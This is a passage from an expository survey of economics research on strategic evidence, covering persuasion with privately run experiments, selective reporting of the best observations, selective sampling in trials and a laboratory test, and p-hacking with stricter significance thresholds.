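In another of Arieli and Stewart's examples, the result that the sender shows supports the opposite of what it would at face value. The sender is like an adviser who wants a client to lean toward the truth without betting heavily on it. The client initially gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and knows that the adviser can run exactly three experiments. The adviser uses one to learn whether the claim is true, keeps that result private, and runs a weak test twice. This test gives a "yes" with probability 0.423 if the claim is true and 0.577 if it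 is false, so at face value a "yes" is evidence against the claim. But if the claim is true, the adviser shows a "yes" whenever there is one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.577² = 2/3. If it is false, they show a "yes" only when both tests give one, which happens with probability 0.577² = 1/3. A client who understands this raises their belief to 2/3 on seeing a "yes".

### Showing that nothing is missing

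If the receiver knows the sender's capacity, the sender can prove that they have hidden nothing. Suppose a regulator knows that a firm can run exactly three experiments after its public one. The firm can run three that reveal nothing, such as coin tosses, and show all three outcomes. This uses up its capacity, so the regulator knows that no result is hidden and need not discount the public one. Dai and colleagues prove that a sender whose capacity is known gets the commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

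This fails if the regulator is unsure how many experiments the firm can run, because a firm that shows three coin tosses might have run a fourth experiment without reporting it.

### Beliefs that tempt the sender to test again

Uncertainty about a sender's capacity doesn't hurt him if he would gain nothing from another experiment. The prosecutor would gain nothing from another after his best public investigation, because a finding of innocence is conclusive and a finding of guilt already wins him the conviction. He can therefore still win 60% of the time, whatever the judge believes about his capacity.

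Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender would not gain by proving any of the possibilities it leaves open, and non-credible otherwise. In their main example, the receiver chooses between actions worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender, which could be a regulator's refusal, limited approval and full approval of a drug. The regulator refuses if the probability that the drug works is below 1/3, gives limited approval between 1/3 and 2/3, and full approval above 2/3. At a belief of 0.5, a firm gets 2 but could get 3 by proving that its drug works, so 0.5 is non-credible. At 0.75, the firm already has full approval, so 0.75 is credible. All beliefs above 0 and below 2/3 are non-credible.

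Suppose 300 of 1,000 drugs work. The firm's best public experiment passes all 300, along with 600 that don't work. Each of the 900 drugs that pass then has exactly a 1/3 chance of working, so the regulator gives them limited approval, and the firm's average payoff is 1.8. If the firm aimed for full approval, it would average 1.35.

Now suppose half of all firms can run one more experiment in private. Those firms would run one that reveals whether the drug works and show the result only if it does. They would prove that 150 of the drugs work and get full approval for them. But the silent firms would then have the other 150 working drugs and all 600 that don't work, so the regulator's belief that a silent firm's drug works would fall to 0.2, and those firms would get nothing. The firm therefore can't reach 1.8 in equilibrium.

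Its best alternative is a stricter public experiment that passes the 300 working drugs and only 375 others. Firms with a spare experiment design it so that a success raises the probability that the drug works to 2/3. They succeed with 150 working drugs and 75 others, show the result and get full approval. The firms that stay silent now have 150 working drugs and 300 others, so the regulator puts the probability that a silent firm's drug works at 1/3, which is just enough for limited approval. The average payoff is 1.575.

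Dai and colleagues derive a general formula for the sender's highest equilibrium payoff. With these numbers, if the firm has no spare experiment with probability p and exactly one otherwise, the formula gives the larger of 1.8 − 0.9p and 1.35 + 0.45p.

| Chance that the firm has no spare experiment | Firm's highest average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.80 |
| 10% | 1.71 |
| 33% | 1.50 |
| 50% | 1.58 |
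| 90% | 1.76 |
| 100% | 1.80 |

The firm loses most when the regulator is quite unsure. If most firms have a spare experiment, those that do are best off using it for a coin toss and showing the outcome, which proves that they are hiding nothing and gets them limited approval. A firm without a spare can't do this, and the regulator gives it limited approval only half the time. The regulator gains nothing from this, but it gains when more than a third of firms have no spare, because some drugs then reach 2/3, where the regulator clearly does better by approving than by refusing.

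### How much uncertainty it takes

Dai and colleagues prove three general theorems. The first covers cases like this one, in which the sender always prefers a higher action and better news gives the receiver reason to choose a higher action. In these cases, if the best public experiment produces only credible beliefs, the sender can get the commitment payoff whatever the receiver believes about the sender's capacity. If the experiment produces a non-credible belief, the sender gets less than the commitment payoff in every equilibrium for some range of beliefs about capacity.

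The second theorem says when wide uncertainty is enough to cause a loss. There must be a possible state of the world in which the sender would always rather prove the truth than accept what the best public experiment would bring them. At a prior of 0.3, a firm whose drug works is in this position, since it can expect limited approval at best. If enough different capacities are reasonably likely, the sender then does worse in every equilibrium than one who commits in advance.

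The proof compares senders with different capacities. A sender with one more experiment than another can copy the other's strategy, then use the extra experiment to learn the truth and show the result if it helps. In the drug example, full approval is worth 1 more than limited approval and the drug works 30% of the time, so each extra experiment would be worth about 0.3 if senders were close to the commitment payoff. No sender can get more than 3, so payoffs cannot keep rising by that much through a long list of likely capacities.

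The third theorem is that if the receiver is nearly certain of the sender's capacity, there is an equilibrium in which the sender gets nearly the commitment payoff. The top and bottom of the table show this.

A non-credible belief does not always lower the sender's payoff. If half of all drugs work, the firm's best public experiment leaves the same regulator with a belief of 1/3 or 2/3 that the drug works, with equal probability, and the firm's average payoff is 2.5. Dai and colleagues show that the firm can still get 2.5 if a third of firms have no private experiments and the rest have at least one, with each higher number half as likely as the number before it. The firm makes its public experiment uninformative. If it has private experiments, it then repeats a test that always favors a working drug and favors a useless one with probability 1/3, until one succeeds or it runs out. The regulator's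 belief is 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after silence. Proving that the drug works would still be better for the firm than silence, but a firm with a working drug stays silent only if it has no private experiments.

Arieli and Stewart's condition for senders who may have no experiments gives the same limit. If the sender cares only about the receiver's action, the chance of having no experiments must not exceed the chance of getting the worst response in the commitment plan, whether the claim is true or false. In that plan, a third of working drugs and two-thirds of useless ones get only limited approval, so up to a third of firms can have no experiments.

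These results all concern the sender's best equilibrium, and others may be much worse for the sender. Dai and colleagues find that if the sender's capacity has no upper limit, an equilibrium always exists in which the sender reveals the whole truth in the public experiment. In this equilibrium, the receiver assumes the worst that the evidence allows, and can do so because the sender could always have hidden one more result. In the running example, the sender then wins acceptance only 30% of the time and the receiver is always right. They also find that the usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria do little to narrow the range.

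### Why the two models give different answers

In the drug example with a prior of 0.3, Arieli and Stewart's main theorem implies that the firm can get 1.8, while Dai and colleagues say that it can't. Arieli and Stewart's senders choose all their experiments at once, but that doesn't explain the disagreement, because the theorem still holds if they see each outcome before choosing the next experiment. The public experiment doesn't explain it either. Dai and colleagues say that all their results except their third theorem hold without it, as long as the sender can always run at least one private experiment.

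The difference comes from what the receiver may believe after an unexpected report. In any equilibrium, Bayes' rule determines the receiver's belief after a report the sender was expected to make, but not after one that was supposed to have zero probability. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows any belief in that case. The firm stays at 1.8 only if a regulator who is unexpectedly shown proof that a drug works still gives it no more than limited approval. Dai and colleagues require the receiver to give zero probability to anything the evidence has ruled out, so the regulator can't respond this way, and a firm with a spare experiment will look for proof.

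Arieli and Stewart's first version, from November 2025, used only the weaker rule. Their November 2026 revision also covers the case where the receiver must respect conclusive evidence. The punishment can then depend on what the sender shows, but it must be a sensible response to some belief consistent with that evidence. If the sender cares only about the receiver's action, such punishments are available exactly when every belief in the commitment plan is credible. The results of the two papers then match: the prosecutor can win 60% of the time, and a firm hoping for limited approval may do worse than it would by committing in advance. If the sender's capacity has no upper limit, Arieli and Stewart's positive result also holds under all the restrictions that Dai and colleagues use.

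The revised result also covers some senders whose preferences depend on the truth. For example, a shopper might investigate how much a product is worth to them and show some of the results to the seller, who sets the price. Suppose the product is worth $1 with probability 0.3 and $2 otherwise. With no other information, the seller charges $2. The seller is willing to charge $1 if the probability of the lower value is at least 0.5, and the shopper can make this happen 60% of the time. The shopper then gains $0.30 on average, while the seller earns $1.40, the same as without information. If the shopper shows unexpected evidence, the seller can assume the product has the highest value consistent with that evidence and charge that much, so the shopper gains nothing.

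### Which assumptions are more plausible

The stricter rule is easier to defend. A regulator with proof that a drug works has no reason to withhold full approval, and the firm knows this.

Arieli and Stewart point out that the rule makes no difference if every experiment has to leave at least some minimum amount of doubt, because the receiver can then dismiss even a very strong result without believing anything the evidence has ruled out. Real trials do leave doubt, so this may seem to favor their more optimistic conclusion. They also note that the receiver may learn something from an unexpected disclosure about the sender's capacity, and therefore about how much the sender could have hidden. This is a good reason to distrust a success from an unusually easy test. But if a firm shows a favorable result from a trial that would pass a useless drug only once in a thousand attempts, the regulator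 can dismiss it only by believing that the firm was extraordinarily lucky or made hundreds of attempts. That is logically possible, but a firm would be unwise to rely on the regulator believing it.

Both models also assume that the receiver knows how likely each capacity is, which is a strong assumption when the receiver can't see the experiments. In the product example, suppose the buyer thinks sellers can run two tests on average, when they can really run ten on average. The seller uses the test with a false-positive rate of 0.2, and the buyer believes that a product with a success has a 0.75 chance of being good. But 71% of bad products get a success, so only 58% of the products the buyer adopts are good. With the payoffs Arieli and Stewart assume, the buyer loses three times as much from a bad product as it gains from a good one, so it would do better to adopt nothing.

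## When does showing the best observations from a larger sample help the receiver?

In the running example, one success picked from ten trials raises the receiver's belief only from 0.3 to 0.324. But most trials also produce a number, such as the average improvement on a depression scale. If the receiver sees that number, the best of ten results can be more informative than one chosen at random.

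*Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a receiver who sees a few random observations with one who sees the same number of the highest observations from a larger sample, and knows that sample's size. Whether selection helps the receiver depends on the shape of the noise distribution.

### Shift and spread

Suppose each trial gives a score equal to 0 plus noise if the claim is false, and 1.68 plus noise if it is true. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is a more detailed version of the test in the running example, because a score above 0.84 has a probability of 0.2 if the claim is false and 0.8 if it is true.

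A receiver who sees one random score should accept the claim if the score is at least 1.35, and will then decide correctly 82.7% of the time. If the sender instead runs ten trials and shows only the highest score, that score will be 1.54 higher on average, whether or not the claim is true. A receiver who knows there were ten trials can correct for this by raising the threshold to about 2.52, so the increase itself does no harm.

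The spread of the highest score matters more. Its standard deviation is 0.59, compared with 1 for a single score, so the highest score measures the truth more precisely once the receiver has subtracted the shift. The receiver now decides correctly 92.8% of the time.

The table shows the same calculation for two other kinds of noise. Exponential noise is never negative and has a long upper tail. Gumbel noise follows a lopsided bell curve with a similar upper tail.

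| Noise | Standard deviation of the highest of 1, 10 and 100 draws | Chance of a correct decision with 1, 10 and 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.00, 0.59, 0.43 | 82.7%, 92.8%, 97.5% |
| Gumbel | 1.28, 1.28, 1.28 | 77.1%, 77.1%, 77.1% |
| Exponential | 1.00, 1.24, 1.28 | 87.0%, 77.6%, 77.1% |

Very large values are rare in a normal distribution, so the highest of ten draws usually falls within a narrow band. They are more common in an exponential distribution, where the highest draw varies a lot from one set of ten to the next.

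Even with normal noise, the receiver would rather see everything. A receiver who saw all ten scores would decide correctly 99.6% of the time, while the highest of ten is slightly less useful than three random scores. Selected observations can still be more useful than a random sample of the same size, which matters most when the receiver has time to look at only a few.

### The condition on the noise

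The condition involves the reverse hazard rate, f(x)/F(x), where f(x) is the probability density at x and F(x) is the probability of a result of at most x. The highest of n draws is at most x only if all n draws are, and the probability of that is F(x)ⁿ. The density of the highest draw is therefore nF(x)ⁿ⁻¹f(x), and its reverse hazard rate is nf(x)/F(x), which is n times the rate for a single draw.

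For Gumbel noise, F(x) = exp(−e⁻ˣ) and the reverse hazard rate is e⁻ˣ. Multiplying this rate by n gives e^−(x − ln n), which is the original rate shifted right by ln n. The whole distribution shifts by the same amount, and once the receiver subtracts ln n, the noise has its original distribution.

For normal noise, the reverse hazard rate falls by a larger proportion with each step to the right. Taking the highest of n draws multiplies this rate by n, which raises the top of the distribution less than the bottom and so narrows it. With ten draws, the 10th percentile rises by 2.10 and the 90th by only 1.03. With exponential noise, the distribution widens instead, as the 10th percentile rises by 1.48 and the 90th by 2.26.

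The general theorem also covers results that are not just truth plus noise, and senders who show several observations. Selection always helps the receiver if the reverse hazard rate is log-supermodular, meaning that the ratio of the rate when the truth is more favorable to the rate when it is less favorable always rises with x. If this ratio always falls, the rate is log-submodular, and selection always harms the receiver. When results are truth plus noise, log-supermodularity means that the logarithm of the noise's reverse hazard rate is concave, as it is for normal noise, and log-submodularity means that it is convex, as it is for exponential noise.

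"Always" here means for every prior and every cost of a mistake, as long as a more favorable truth gives the receiver more reason to choose a higher action. An earlier draft, *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018), adds that the harmful case arises only when results have no upper limit. It also shows that when the sender reports one observation of truth plus noise, more selection always helps if and only if the logarithm of −ln F(x) is concave.

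The common assumption of normal noise is not safe for data with frequent outliers. The exact test implies that selection always harms the receiver if the noise has a decreasing hazard rate, as in the Pareto distribution, which economists often use to model large incomes.

Many distributions fit neither case. In a 2017 draft of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen consider uniform noise, which is equally likely to take any value in a fixed range. Selection pushes results toward the top of the range, so it helps a receiver who demands strong evidence but harms one who would accept on weak evidence. Selection has the opposite effects under Laplace noise, which has exponential tails on both sides.

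A receiver can sometimes check which case applies, even if the sender has already selected the data. Selection multiplies −ln F(x) by n, which doesn't change whether its logarithm is concave or convex. Di Tillio and colleagues therefore suggest plotting the distribution of results from many sites and looking at its curvature. This requires many selected results, so it would not help a receiver who has only one.

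### Showing the best results or those above a cutoff

A sender might instead show a result only if it clears a fixed cutoff. Unlike showing the highest of ten results, this harms the receiver when the noise is normally distributed, even if the receiver knows the cutoff.

Suppose a journal prints one random score from among those above 1.68. The receiver sees a high score whether the claim is true or false, and doesn't learn how many scores fell short. The receiver can learn only from how far the score exceeds the cutoff, and decides correctly 74.1% of the time, compared with 82.7% for an unselected score. The highest of ten scores is more informative because the receiver also learns that the other nine were lower.

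### What happens as the sample grows

Suppose each result is the truth plus noise, and the receiver sees only the highest. The discussion-paper version of *Strategic Sample Selection* (2017, revised 2020) shows that, as the number of trials increases indefinitely, the receiver learns the whole truth if and only if the noise's ordinary hazard rate grows without bound. This rate, f(x)/(1 − F(x)), is the density at x divided by the probability of a value above x. It grows without bound for normal noise, and also for noise with a maximum possible value, where the best result ends up above the truth by almost exactly that maximum.

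The hazard rate of exponential noise is always 1, so the receiver never learns the truth with certainty, however large the sample. As the sample grows, the highest draw behaves more like Gumbel noise, so both rows of the first table end at 77.1%.

With normal noise, the best of n observations becomes more informative only slowly as n grows. Its standard deviation shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(2 ln n). If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, that of the best observation is 0.43 with 100 draws and still about 0.25 with a million.

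The limit also depends on fine details of the noise distribution's tail. Di Tillio and colleagues consider noise with a density proportional to exp(−|x|ˢ), where s = 1 gives Laplace noise and s = 2 gives normal noise. The receiver eventually learns the truth for any s above 1, even 1.001, but not for s = 1. No realistic dataset could distinguish 1 from 1.001, so a receiver shouldn't rely on this result to trust the best of a huge number of trials. The improvement from 1 to 10 draws depends much less on the extreme tail.

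### Exams, auctions and juries

An examiner who has time to mark one answer can set a question at random or let the student choose from ten. If the noise in students' performance is normal and they know which question suits them best, the examiner learns more by letting them choose. Every student will score higher than on a random question, but the scores will depend less on luck. Di Tillio and colleagues show that if offering extra questions takes little enough effort, the best exam gives students some choice. This saves marking time because a few answers to chosen questions can replace a larger number of answers to random ones.

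In an auction of several identical items, the winning bids come from the bidders with the most optimistic estimates of what the items are worth. Adding bidders while keeping the number of items fixed is therefore a form of selection. Di Tillio and colleagues find that the winning bids can become less informative as bidders are added, although economists have usually expected more competition to bring more private information into prices. This requires bidders' estimates to have a log-submodular reverse hazard rate, as they do with exponential noise, which is not an unusual condition.

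In some trials, lawyers can dismiss some potential jurors without giving a reason, which is called a peremptory challenge. If only the defense could do this, the remaining jurors would be the most favorable to the defendant, as in the examples above. When both sides can, they remove opposite extremes and leave the middle. Di Tillio and colleagues model this as showing the median observation. Suppose the biases of three potential jurors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each side removes the juror it likes least. The remaining juror's bias then has a standard deviation of 0.67.

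### Does the sender gain?

Better information for the receiver helps the sender only if it makes acceptance more likely. In the running example, the receiver starts out inclined to refuse. With normal noise, showing the highest of ten scores instead of a random one raises the chance of acceptance from 25.2% to 30.9%, so both sides gain. With exponential noise, it lowers the chance from 43.0% to 33.0%, and both sides lose. Di Tillio and colleagues call the exponential case a credibility crisis, because both sides would be better off if the sender couldn't choose which score to show.

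When the noise is normal, showing the best observations from a larger sample gives the receiver better information. If the receiver is initially inclined to accept, this information leads them to refuse more often, which helps them and hurts the sender.

Extra trials also cost money. With Gumbel noise, the receiver fully adjusts for them, so the sender pays more without being accepted any more often. One example is the firm that ran two unrequested trials to sell its patent.

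A receiver who could ban selection may still choose to allow it. In Di Tillio and colleagues' example, the receiver thinks the claim has a 0.5 probability of being true and is indifferent between accepting and refusing it, so the sender gains acceptance half the time with no evidence. Showing one random score with normal noise also leads to acceptance half the time, so the sender has no reason to pay for a trial. Acceptance becomes more likely if the sender can run two trials and show the better score, which can give the sender a reason to pay for them.

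With the scores used here, the chance of acceptance rises to 51.1%, and the receiver decides correctly 84.7% of the time instead of 50%. But the sender will run the two trials only if together they cost less than about 1.1% of what acceptance is worth.

### When the receiver doesn't know how many trials there were

So far the receiver has known n. The first column of percentages below shows how well a receiver who knows n would do, and the second shows how well an unwary receiver, who mistakes the highest score for a randomly chosen one, would do. Both columns assume a prior of 0.3 and normal noise.

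| Trials the sender runs | Correct decisions, receiver knows n | Correct decisions, receiver assumes one trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| 2 | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| 3 | 88.1% | 81.4% |
| 10 | 92.8% | 57.5% |

The unwary receiver does slightly better when the sender picks the better of two scores. Without selection, this receiver rejects 37% of true claims, and selection corrects more of these errors than it adds false acceptances. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that for normal noise and any fixed n, a sufficiently skeptical receiver gains from selection even without suspecting it. But a receiver who doesn't know n can't rely on this result. With ten trials, the unwary receiver here does much worse than if they refused every claim, which would be correct 70% of the time.

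If the prior is 0.5 and the noise is symmetric, an unwary receiver does exactly as well with the better of two scores as with one random score. In the example, the receiver accepts any score above 0.84. Showing the better of two raises the acceptance rate from 80% to 96% for true claims and from 20% to 36% for false ones, so the gain and the loss cancel.

If a receiver suspects selection but is unsure how much there was, a very good score may be a sign of a long search. Suppose half of all firms run one trial and report its score, while the other half run 100 and report the highest. The receiver knows this but can't tell the two types of firm apart.

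| Score shown | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.54 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 |
| 3.5 | 0.61 |

A score of 1.5 probably came from a firm that ran one trial, and is fairly good evidence. A score of 2.5 is weaker evidence, because the highest score in 100 trials of a false claim would be about that high. Only a much higher score makes a true claim likely again. A firm with both scores would therefore prefer to show the 1.5, so the receiver can no longer assume that every firm shows its best result.

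When the receiver is less uncertain about n, the earlier conclusions mostly hold. Di Tillio and colleagues compare one random draw with a draw that is equally likely to be random or the better of two. With normal noise, the second is often better for the receiver, unless the receiver was already strongly inclined to accept. With Gumbel noise, any uncertainty about n hurts the receiver, because they don't know how much to subtract.

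### Choosing patients or places

A researcher can also select before the experiment begins. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) compares three ways to do this with private information. The researcher can run the trial on people for whom the treatment works best (selective sampling), give the treatment to people who would have done well anyway (selective assignment), or run several experiments and choose which to report (selective reporting).

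In their simple model, where outcomes are either good or bad, a receiver who needs strong evidence loses from selective sampling and selective reporting but gains from selective assignment. A researcher who sorts patients by how they would do untreated uses information about differences between patients that would otherwise add noise to the comparison, and a receiver who expects the sorting can make use of it. A more lenient receiver, who would reject the treatment only after very bad news, gains from selective sampling instead, because a treatment that fails even where the researcher hoped it would work probably fails elsewhere too.

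Both kinds of selection occur in practice. Di Tillio and colleagues cite Kenneth Schulz's account of investigators who held sealed envelopes up to the light to see which treatment the next patient would get. Schulz and colleagues also found that trials with poor concealment reported treatment effects about 40% larger than trials with good concealment. For selective sampling, Di Tillio and colleagues cite Hunt Allcott's study of 111 trials of an energy-saving program in the United States. The trials covered more than 8 million people in all, but the early ones tended to take place where the program worked best, so they overstated its effect elsewhere.

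### A laboratory test

In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) tested selective sampling with games in a Montreal laboratory. A treatment is equally likely to work or fail at each of two sites. The researcher tests it at one site, and the evaluator sees the result and decides whether to adopt it at both. An evaluator who adopts it earns 50 points for each site where it works but gives up a fixed sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. The researcher earns 100 points if the evaluator adopts it and nothing otherwise.

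If the researcher picks a site blindly, adoption is worth 75 points on average after a success and 25 after a failure. In the other version, the researcher first learns whether the treatment works at one site. They should test there if it does and at the other site if it doesn't. This raises the chance of a success from 50% to 75%, but adoption after a success is then worth only 67 points on average. A failure means that the treatment works at neither site.

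Eighteen researchers and 18 evaluators played 30 rounds without private information and then 30 rounds with it, changing partners at random. Another 18 evaluators played against a computer that followed the researcher's best strategy. Human researchers followed that strategy 83.9% of the time, and a third of them did so in every round.

The evaluators adjusted much less than they should have. The table shows how often those facing human researchers adopted the treatment.

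| Cost of adoption and test result | Blind choice: predicted, observed | Informed choice: predicted, observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points, failure | 100%, 60.0% | 0%, 43.1% |
| 40 points, success | 100%, 90.6% | 100%, 90.3% |
| 70 points, success | 100%, 51.0% | 0%, 46.1% |

Evaluators changed their behavior more clearly when they played against the computer. When adoption cost 10 points, for example, they adopted after a failure 87.5% of the time if the choice of site was blind and 37.3% if it was informed. Uncertainty about what human researchers would do may therefore explain some of the weak response. But evaluators who knew the computer's strategy still adopted after a success 46.3% of the time when the cost was 70 points, although theory predicts they never should.

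The receivers' mistakes protected the researchers. Degan and colleagues used the observed choices to calculate a researcher's expected rate of adoption, so the estimate doesn't depend on the luck of particular draws.

| Cost of adoption | Predicted adoption, blind and informed | Expected adoption from observed choices, blind and informed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100%, 75% | 75.9%, 75.5% |
| 40 points | 50%, 75% | 59.0%, 64.5% |
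| 70 points | 50%, 0% | 29.2%, 33.7% |

In theory, private information should have hurt researchers at the lowest and highest costs. In the experiment, they gained from it at costs of 40 and 70 points and did very slightly worse at 10 points, a difference well within chance. Degan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers always benefited is therefore too strong. The rounds with private information always came second, so practice could explain some of the differences.

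Evaluators' expected earnings changed in the directions the theory predicts. Across both groups of evaluators, they rose from 46.2 to 48.2 points when adoption cost 10, and from 54.2 to 57.3 when it cost 40. When it cost 70, they fell from 69.9 to 68.4, both below the 70 points an evaluator would have earned by ignoring the evidence and refusing every time.

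## How does trying many analyses of one dataset change what a result means?

A significant result is weaker evidence if the researcher tried many analyses of one dataset and reported the best. It is usually weakened less than if the researcher had run the same number of separate trials and reported the best, because analyses of the same data tend to agree. The search also has a limit, unlike a series of new trials, because a dataset allows only a finite number of reasonable analyses and repeating one gives the same answer.

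### Searching and forking

In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (1983), the economist Edward Leamer showed that the same data on American murder rates could suggest that executions prevented murders or caused them, depending on the choice of control variables. Readers who saw only a few of the analyses could not tell how much the conclusion depended on that choice.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn measured the effect of such choices in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They simulated experiments with no real effect and gave the researcher four freedoms: to choose between two outcome measures or average them, to add ten people per group if the first result was not significant, to control for gender, and to drop one of three experimental conditions. Each freedom alone raised the false-positive rate from 5% to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%. They also ran a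 real experiment and reported that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger (p = 0.04).

Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken pointed out in 2013 that even a researcher who runs only one analysis can have a raised false-positive rate if the choice of analysis depends on the data. They called this the garden of forking paths. Suppose a firm tries a useless drug on men and women. The analyst sees that the women improved more and tests, at the 5% level, whether the drug helps women. If the men had improved more, the analyst would have tested men. The analyst runs only one test, but it is significant whenever either group would have given a significant result, so its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%.

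Some choices that depend on the data don't raise the false positive rate. If the analyst had picked whichever group had more patients, the rate would still be 5%, because a group's size is unrelated to whether chance favored the drug there. The problem arises when a different result would have led to a different analysis. The analyst's intentions don't change how strong the evidence is, but someone who searches deliberately will search longer when more is at stake.

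### Why twenty analyses are not twenty experiments

If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of false claims at the 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Rubin describes this figure as an upper bound. Two analyses that differ by one control variable use almost the same information, so if one gives a false positive, the other probably will too.

The table shows how much this matters when 20 analyses test the same claim and every pair is equally correlated. The last column assumes a prior of 0.3, a power of 0.8 for each analysis, and a receiver who knows that the researcher could try all 20 and would report any significant result.

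| Correlation between analyses | Chance of at least one significant result if the claim is false | Probability that the claim is true after a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 8% | 0.83 |
| 1 (the same as a single analysis) | 5% | 0.87 |

If analyses of one dataset have a correlation of 0.9, running 1,000 of them produces at least one false positive only about a third of the time, while 1,000 independent tests are practically certain to produce one. A failed analysis also discourages researchers from trying again more than a failed independent test does. If the claim is false and the first analysis is not significant, a second one with a correlation of 0.9 has only a 2% chance of being significant, compared with 5% for a test on new data.

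Correlation limits only what a researcher can gain from luck. Analyses also disagree because some are wrong, for example because they omit a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. A larger sample reduces random error but not this bias, so a biased analysis becomes more likely to give a significant result as the sample grows. Rubin notes that false-positive rates don't cover such systematic errors. A researcher who can choose among biased analyses may therefore do much better than the table suggests.

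### A threshold that allows for the search

A journal that knew how many tests researchers ran could set a stricter significance threshold to compensate, but researchers might respond by running more tests. McCloskey and Michaillat (2026), in *Critical Values Robust to P-Hacking*, look for a threshold that still works after researchers have adjusted to it.

In one model, a researcher collects a sample and tests it, then either submits a result or collects another sample of the same size. The researcher gains more from a significant result than from a non-significant one, and can submit the best result so far. The project ends at an unpredictable deadline, such as when funding runs out or a rival publishes first. The researcher has probability γ of finishing each test before the deadline.

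This researcher, like the sender with free public trials, loses nothing by continuing after a failure, so they keep testing until they get a significant result or run out of time.

Let s be the probability that one test of a false claim is significant. A researcher who finishes the first test succeeds on it with probability s, on the second with probability (1 − s)γs, and so on. The total is:

s/(1 − γ(1 − s))

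If s is 0.05 and γ is 0.8, the false-positive rate is 0.05/0.24, or 21%. This is s multiplied by the average number of tests, which is 1/0.24, or 4.2, counting one that the deadline interrupts.

Dividing 5% by 4.2 gives a stricter threshold of 1.2%, but that isn't strict enough. Significant results are now harder to get, so the researcher runs 4.8 tests on average and the false-positive rate is 5.7%. To bring the rate down to a target α, the threshold has to allow for the searching that it causes itself. Setting the formula above equal to α and solving for s gives:

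s = α(1 − γ)/(1 − αγ)

For a target of 5%, the significance level for each test is 1.04%. The researcher still runs 4.8 tests on average, and 4.8 × 1.04% is 5%. McCloskey and Michaillat's rule of thumb is to use one-fifth of the usual significance level. In an earlier version of their paper, *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values* (2020), they calculate that a two-sided test should require an estimate 2.57 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96.

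The new, stricter threshold restores the meaning of a significant result, although the researcher still collects several samples and hides most of them. Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 0.3 and a single test at the usual threshold has a power of 0.8. A significant result from a single honest test would raise the probability to 0.87. After this kind of search, a significant result raises it to only 0.66 at the usual threshold, but to 0.88 at the stricter one.

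One-fifth is a rough figure. McCloskey and Michaillat estimate γ from the share of studies that researchers start but never finish. Depending on how they count abandoned work, that share is between 9% and 27% for 249 social science studies and between 14% and 24% for medical studies. The corresponding thresholds range from about 0.5% to 1.4%.

They also show that the threshold keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% if earlier failures don't make the next test more likely to succeed. Analyses of one dataset usually meet this condition, as the drop from 5% to 2% in the earlier example illustrates. But a researcher can run another analysis much faster than another study, so γ should be higher for analyses, which requires a stricter threshold, though data on abandoned studies can't show how much stricter.

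### Redrawing an estimate or nudging it

Searches for a significant result differ in how far each step moves the estimate. In *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026) adopt Uri Simonsohn's distinction between fast and slow p-hacking. In fast p-hacking, the researcher puts in the work to get a completely new estimate, for example by repeating an experiment and discarding the first attempt. In slow p-hacking, the researcher makes small changes, such as moving the cutoff for outliers, until the estimate just reaches significance. The further the estimate has to move, the more work this takes.

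Cai and colleagues ask how slow and fast p-hacking each affect the average published estimate when journals already favor significant results. Suppose the true effect is 1, each estimate has a standard error of 1, and journals favor estimates of at least 1.96. Slow p-hackers raise any estimate between 1.5 and 1.96 to 1.96. Fast p-hackers draw a second estimate if the first is not significant, and submit the higher one.

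| How journals treat non-significant results | Average published estimate without p-hacking | With slow p-hacking | With fast p-hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish them half as often as significant ones | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.78 |
| Never publish them | 2.49 | 2.25 | 2.49 |

Slow p-hacking brings the average published estimate closer to the truth when journals publish only significant results, because the nudged estimates have a test statistic of 1.96, the lowest that journals accept, and so pull the average down. It raises the average when journals also publish many non-significant results, because it inflates estimates and makes the inflated ones more likely to be published.

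Fast p-hacking lets researchers hide low estimates. It makes no difference in the bottom row because the journals would have rejected those estimates anyway. Cai and colleagues prove that fast p-hacking never reduces the bias, and that slow p-hacking increases it when journals are only slightly selective but reduces it when they are selective enough. Banning slow p-hacking could therefore make published estimates less accurate.

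In the example, slow p-hacking makes each significant result weaker evidence for a receiver who has to accept or refuse a claim, even though the average estimate is more accurate. Nudging raises the chance of a significant result from 17% to 31% if the effect is 1, and from 2.5% to 6.7% if there is no effect, so the likelihood ratio of a significant result falls from 6.7 to 4.6. Cai and colleagues say their results concern only the bias of estimates and not, for example, the number of false positives.

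They fit the model to two literatures, using the most significant estimate from each study or paper. The first covers nudges, which are changes in how people are offered a choice, such as making the healthy option the default.

| | Nudges | Development aid and growth |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated true average effect | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Average in published work | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Estimated published average without p-hacking | 0.96 | 0.12 |
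| Effect of p-hacking on the bias | 54% smaller | 27% larger |

Effects are measured in standard deviations for nudges and as partial correlations for aid. Neither true average is significantly different from zero. The third row depends heavily on the model, because nobody has observed a literature on nudges without p-hacking. Cai and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. They assume, among other things, that true effects follow a normal distribution and that researchers redraw at most once, although they report similar results when they relax the limit on redraws.

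### When a stricter threshold encourages faking

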